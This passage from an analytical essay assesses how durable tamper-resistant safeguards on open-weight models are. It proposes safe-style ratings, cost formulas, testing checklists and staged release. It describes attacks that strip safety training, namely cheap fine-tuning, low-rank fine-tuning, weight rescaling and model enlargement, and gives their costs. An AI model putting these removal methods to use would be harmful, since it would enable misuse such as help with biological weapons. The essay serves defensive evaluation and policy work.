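The developer has to leave the safeguard's benefit out of the decision. If a model tests slightly above the acceptable limit, the developer will be tempted to count on the safeguard to make up the difference, which would make the release depend on the safeguard's durability. One way to prevent this is to set the limit first, test the model against it with the safeguard removed, and only then consider how well the safeguard works.

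Assuming that safeguards will be removed also changes which ones are worth having. Refusal training and data filtering are still worth doing because they are cheap, but few developers would accept the loss of general ability that TAR caused for a safeguard that would not affect the release decision. Thinking Machines Lab recommends that companies building products on Inkling add separate filters for requests and replies.

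Some models will fail the test, and under this approach developers can offer only restricted access to them. Thinking Machines suggests a monitored online service, fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, and early access for vetted defenders, with wider release once the evidence supports it. It adds that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. But while a model remains too dangerous without its safeguard, a developer can justify publishing the weights only by showing that the safeguard will last.

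OpenAI wrote that if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, even small open models could reach its High capability threshold. It said that continuing to release models safely would probably require new approaches, such as methods that stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. One example it cited was TAR, which Qi and colleagues had broken eight months earlier.

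## What would make a durability claim fit to rely on

If a model is too dangerous to release without its safeguard, the developer has to show that removing the safeguard takes more resources than the relevant attackers will spend, for as long as that matters. Nobody has shown this for a published defence. People who rate safes face a similar problem and handle it by claiming much less.

### A rating in place of a promise

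Any safe can be opened eventually, so a rating records how long a safe resisted and what kind of attack it faced. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, written by a vendor, describes the test behind TL-15, the 15-minute rating that Qi and colleagues compare to a durability claim. Two skilled testers study the maker's drawings, then try to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. Only the time they spend using their tools counts. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) lists TL-15 under attacks on the door and front face, so the rating does not cover the other sides.

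US government ratings for vault doors give a separate time for each kind of attack. One class of door has to withstand 20 hours of work by someone trying to leave no trace, 30 minutes of covert work and 10 minutes of force. The average of these times is nearly seven hours, which would dangerously mislead a buyer worried about force.

A claim about an open-weight model could be just as specific.

| | TL-15 safe | Open-weight safeguard |
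|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Two skilled testers with the maker's drawings | A stated level of skill, with the weights, paper and code |
| Tools | Common burglary tools | Each kind of modification tested, and the kinds left out |
| Budget | 15 minutes of working time | Computing, data and days of work |
| Object | The door and front face | The exact weights for release, including their size |
| Success | An open door or a six-square-inch hole | A stated score on a named test, with little loss of general ability |
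| Date | Matters little, because burglary tools change slowly | When testing ended and when the claim lapses |

Tse and colleagues describe four groups of attackers: ordinary users with ready-made methods, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's own. Because altered weights spread, a durability claim has to cover the most capable group that might share them, even if the model developer is mainly worried about amateurs.

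A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in that time, but no one will interrupt a person who is altering a downloaded model. The money and skill needed to remove a model's safeguard are therefore better measures of its strength than the time needed.

The most useful feature of the TL-15 test is that testers use up the whole budget stated in the rating. A safeguard rated against a $10,000 attacker should likewise have survived testers who spent at least $10,000 on computing. At under $20 per 1,000-step attack, $10,000 would have paid for more than 500 attempts on TAR.

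### Five checks and the mistakes they catch

Qi and colleagues drew a five-item checklist from their re-test, and each item would have exposed a mistake in the work on RepNoise or TAR.

They advise testers to repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, because defenders can't control which seeds an attacker uses. This would have caught the failure of both teams to vary the order of the training examples properly. The checklist doesn't say how many repeats are enough. If an attack works in a share *p* of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once is

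*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

An attack that works 10% of the time must be run 29 times to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which would cost up to $580 at TAR's prices. Five runs, the number Qi and colleagues used, give that chance only for attacks that work almost half the time.

Evaluators should also use popular, well-tested attack software. RepNoise's own attack code wasted part of its training on questions and filler, which a standard library would have avoided. Qi and colleagues also found that the collection of questions behind RepNoise's tests listed some questions several times with conflicting safety labels. The RepNoise team had not reconciled the labels, so some unsuitable examples may have ended up among the harmful ones. Better software would not have fixed this problem, because someone had to inspect the data.

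Defenders should also either claim resistance only to attacks the defence reliably withstands or search widely among the attacks the claim covers. TAR's developers claimed resistance to fine-tuning in general, but low-rank fine-tuning and fine-tuning with gentler first steps both defeated TAR. A full search is expensive. Five options for each of six settings make 15,625 attacks, which at $20 each would cost $312,500 before any repeats. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and add that researchers do not yet know which attacks are redundant. Automated search helps, and *TamperBench* used it with 40 trials for each attack on each model.

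Narrowing the claim takes less work and is honest, but the narrower claim may not support a release, because attackers can use attacks the claim doesn't cover. Casper and colleagues report that pruning models, merging them or compressing their weights can weaken safety, and found that researchers had not yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant training.

The checklist also includes a broad set of ordinary ability and safety tests. These would have shown how badly TAR had damaged the model's mathematical ability, and that it had made the model more willing to help with other harmful requests. The last item is to use the word "unlearning" cautiously. A defence described this way should at least pass the two tests that TAR failed, a change of question format and fine-tuning on unrelated data, though passing both does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

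The five checks come from only two case studies, so a defence could pass them all and still fail. They are most useful as a minimum. The third check can reveal a lot even with a small search. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked ten earlier defences with ordinary fine-tuning at several step sizes, and none withstood every size. TAR would have appeared to work if tested only at the smallest size, where it held out for all 510 steps. At each of the four larger sizes, its biosecurity score passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, depending on the size.

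Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Inventors of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other people run the attacks, the best defences applied after pretraining withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

### Whether a proof could replace testing

A mathematical proof could establish a minimum removal cost, which failed attacks cannot. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out in October what such a proof would have to show. They start from the hitting time, the number of training steps that an attack needs:

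τ(θ; *a*) = min { *t* : mean *E*(θₜ, *H*) ≤ ε }

Here θ is the published weights, θₜ is the weights after *t* steps of attack *a*, and *H* is the attacker's training data. *E* is the model's error on that data, averaged over the attack's random choices, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as successful. A certificate is a number *B*, calculated from the published model, that satisfies

*B* ≤ min τ(θ; *a*), taken over every attack *a* in a stated family

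This is a guaranteed minimum for the removal cost, counted in steps.

Rosati and colleagues show with a tiny model that an attacker can quickly teach a model a dangerous subject it contains nothing about. The amount of harmful information left in a model is therefore not a sufficient basis for a durability certificate.

Let the input *X* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the right answer *Y* be the same as *X*. The model has one weight, *a*, and outputs *aX*. Its developer publishes it with *a* = 0, so it outputs zero whatever the input, and its output carries no information about the answer. The model's error is

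½(*a* − 1)²

At *a* = 0, the slope of this error is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and takes the model from no relevant information to zero error. A certificate based only on information would also have to hold for this model, so it could never guarantee that training a model to perfect accuracy takes more than one step.

Information measures what a model's outputs reveal now, whereas the speed of an attack depends on how the outputs change when the weights change. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model with two weights that outputs *abX* for an input *X*. If the developer publishes it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one training step restores it. If both weights are zero, the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the model. The outputs are zero in both cases and reveal nothing, but the hitting time, meaning the number of training steps needed to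 restore the model, is one in the first case and infinite in the second.

The same thing can happen in real models, because rescaling some of a network's weights and compensating in others can leave every output unchanged. Rosati and colleagues rescaled a small language model that had undergone unlearning, and recovery fell from 280 steps to 25, though they made that comparison only once. They also rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models, the strongest published case for data filtering. The table shows the median number of steps, over three runs, that each model took to answer 60% of its training questions correctly.

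| *Deep Ignorance* model | As published | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 150 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 125 | 225 |

Rosati and colleagues describe the resistance reported by O'Brien and colleagues as an artefact of how the weights are arranged. The filtered model could be made as fast as the published unfiltered one, and the unfiltered model could be made slower than both versions of the filtered one, even with no data removed.

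That wording is too strong for the evidence. The attacks lasted only 293 steps, and the closest match was on questions the models had trained on. On questions held back from training, the rescaled filtered model reached 54% and the published unfiltered one 60%, though with three runs each the gap could be due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues had also trained on technical documents for up to 10,000 steps, which is a different attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. The narrower result still matters because a filtered model's resistance, measured in training steps, depends partly on something an attacker can easily change before training begins.

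The February paper approached the problem from the other direction, by trying to build a model that is slow to train. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, a well-known result gives the number of steps that guarantees success for the best method that uses only gradients:

*k* = √(2*LD*² / ε) − 1

*L* measures how sharply the loss can curve, *D* is the distance from the published weights to the attacker's goal, and ε is now the gap from the lowest possible loss that the attacker will accept. Sharper curves force smaller steps, so raising *L* by a factor of 10,000 raises *k* about a hundredfold. SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, makes the curves much sharper while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. With SpecDef set high enough, the ordinary fine-tuning runs they tried ruined the model instead of restoring the dangerous ability. General test scores before the attack changed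 by at most about one percentage point.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that a well-informed attacker can undo the defence. The attacker enlarges the model to make the curves gentle again, and the enlargement grows only with the logarithm of the factor the defender used. If the defender squares that factor, the attacker's extra work doubles. Under fairly standard assumptions, the proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They still see a use for such methods against accidental misuse.

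The formula for *k* gives a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack may need fewer, so the formula is not a certificate either. A certificate would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every point along every permitted route, including routes that start with a rescaled model. Nobody has one for a large language model. Even if one existed, it would count steps instead of dollars and would not apply to attacks outside the stated family. For now, claims about determined attackers have to rest on tests, although a proof can support a claim about accidents.

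### A budget that buys more every year

The removal cost also has to stay high enough as computing gets cheaper. If an attacker has a budget *b* and costs fall by a factor *g* each year, a safeguard that must hold for *t* years needs a removal cost today of at least

*R*₀ = *b* × *g*ᵗ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that the cost of reaching that level falls about 4.2-fold a year. The table shows how much removing a safeguard would have to cost today for it to hold for three years.

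| Attacker's budget | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | about $27,000 | about $740,000 |
| $1 million | about $2.7 million | about $74 million |

The higher rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary progress. It describes the cost of training a new model from scratch, where much of the gain may come from better designs and training data. An attacker is stuck with the published model's design and benefits only from better fine-tuning methods. Progress in methods also comes in jumps, so an average over past years may be a poor guide to the next three. The lower rate is also flawed, because it assumes that attack methods don't improve at all.

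Neither rate allows for somebody finding a much better attack. TAR was claimed to resist thousands of steps, but just over four months later it could be removed for under $20, and the price of computing had nothing to do with the change. The figures in the table are therefore best read as minimums, and a careful developer would add a large margin to them.

A budget of $10,000 is also modest. People who can pay for the materials and equipment to make a weapon are unlikely to give up over a computing bill of that size, and OpenAI assumed an attacker with up to seven figures to spend. But a safeguard can protect a model only until attackers can afford to train an equivalent. Suppose that training a biological model like Evo 2 costs $10 million today. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, an attacker could train a similar one for $100,000 in a little over three years. At 1.4-fold, that would take almost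 14 years. At the higher rate, no safeguard could keep out an attacker with $1 million for three years, because training a replacement would have to cost $74 million today, as the table shows, rather than $10 million.

Existing safeguards fall far short of these figures. The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost at most about $170. If that is roughly the cost of removal for a model with 7 billion parameters, the $27,000 target is about 160 times higher. Removal might cost more for larger models. In the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the cost of recovery grew at a rate between linear and quadratic in model size. At 700 billion parameters, linear growth would give a cost of $17,000, which is below both three-year targets for a $10,000 attacker. Quadratic growth would give $1.7 million, which is above both. We don't know which rate is closer for language models,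 and larger models might need fewer examples to relearn a subject, which would hold the cost down.

### Measures before and after release

Independent testers of a model should get the weights, the training code and a full account of the defence, just as people who test safes get the maker's drawings. They also need time to design adaptive attacks. The formula for *R*₀ gives a minimum for their computing budget. To match what an attacker could do with $10,000 three years from now, they would have to spend between $27,000 and $740,000 today. Most university groups that invent defences cannot afford the larger sum, but a company that trains leading models can, so the developer that wants to rely on a defence should pay for the test.

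That creates a conflict of interest, since testers who want more work may be lenient with the client. A fee that doesn't depend on the result would help, as would a right to publish without the developer's approval, which METR did not have when it reviewed gpt-oss. A large budget isn't enough either, since testers could spend $740,000 on variants of one attack and learn very little. The result also applies only to the model they tested. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

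A paid challenge can bring in people with other ideas. Someone with a 20% chance of winning a $100,000 prize has a financial reason to try only if the attempt costs less than $20,000, so the prize has to be several times the removal cost it is meant to test. An unclaimed prize is some evidence that the protection is strong, but it may just mean that few able people heard about the challenge or had time to try. A developer also can't hand dangerous weights to every entrant. It could admit only vetted teams, or use the same method to protect harmless knowledge and let anyone attack that, although success there might not carry over to the dangerous knowledge.

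Waiting before relying on a new method costs less. A developer that used only methods at least a year old would have avoided all four of the defences with dated failures, in some cases only just. This need not delay the model's release, because the year runs from the method's publication. But a defence that nobody attacks for a year is no better tested than a new one, so, as with TL-15, only time spent trying to break it should count. A developer could ask how many days skilled people have spent on this, and commission more testing if the answer is close to none.

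An expiry date follows from the cost formula. Rearranged, it gives the number of years for which a safeguard stays above an attacker's budget:

*t* = ln(*R*₀ / *b*) / ln *g*

If good evidence put the cost of removing a safeguard at $100,000, an attacker with $10,000 could afford to remove it after 6.8 years at the lower rate of decline and after 1.6 years at the higher one. The rate is so uncertain that an exact expiry date would be falsely precise, so a developer should use the shorter figure. A published break should end the claim immediately.

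An expiry date on a durability claim is useful mainly before release, because it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that needs three years for defences to catch up can see that 1.6 years is too short. A regulator could also refuse a filing that cites an expired result, and people responsible for defences would know roughly when to expect the safeguard to fail.

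Staged access lets people use the model while testers work. The developer can offer it online, give vetted researchers more access, and keep the option of stopping. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this as a step towards open release would usually not restrict the data customers train on, because it would want to see realistic misuse. This would show what customers try and whether the safeguard survives it, though a patient attacker would wait for the weights.

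Other halfway arrangements are less practical. A developer can split a model between the user's device and its own servers, but generating each word then requires communication between the two, and Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading model. Staged access through an ordinary online service is much easier, but it withholds most of the benefits of open weights during testing, so the developer should say at the start how long it will test and what result would stop it from releasing the weights.

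### One claim rewritten

TAR's first abstract claimed that its safeguards would survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. With the evidence available by February 2026, a bounded version might read:

> On Llama models with 8 billion parameters, TAR kept the biosecurity score low in some fine-tuning runs and failed in others. The best attacks raised the score from about 25% to more than 60%, using less than $20 of computing and no unusual skill. Low-rank fine-tuning also removed the safeguard. The defended model lost much of its ability in mathematics and programming. These results do not cover larger models, and any cheaper attack will make them out of date.

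Managers at the company with the 400-billion-parameter model, which could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, could easily conclude from the original wording that removing the safeguard is a major project. With the bounded version, they could estimate the cost. Each training step costs about 50 times as much on their model as on one with 8 billion parameters. If the same number of steps works, an attack would cost about $1,000, and someone with $10,000 could make ten attempts on the day of release.

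To keep that person out for three years, the company needs a removal cost of at least $27,000 and perhaps $740,000. It can't count on TAR working better on a larger model until it has paid testers to check. Until testers have spent a comparable sum attacking the defended model and failed, the company should keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model through a monitored service. In the meantime, it can publish a weaker model that would be acceptable with no safeguard.
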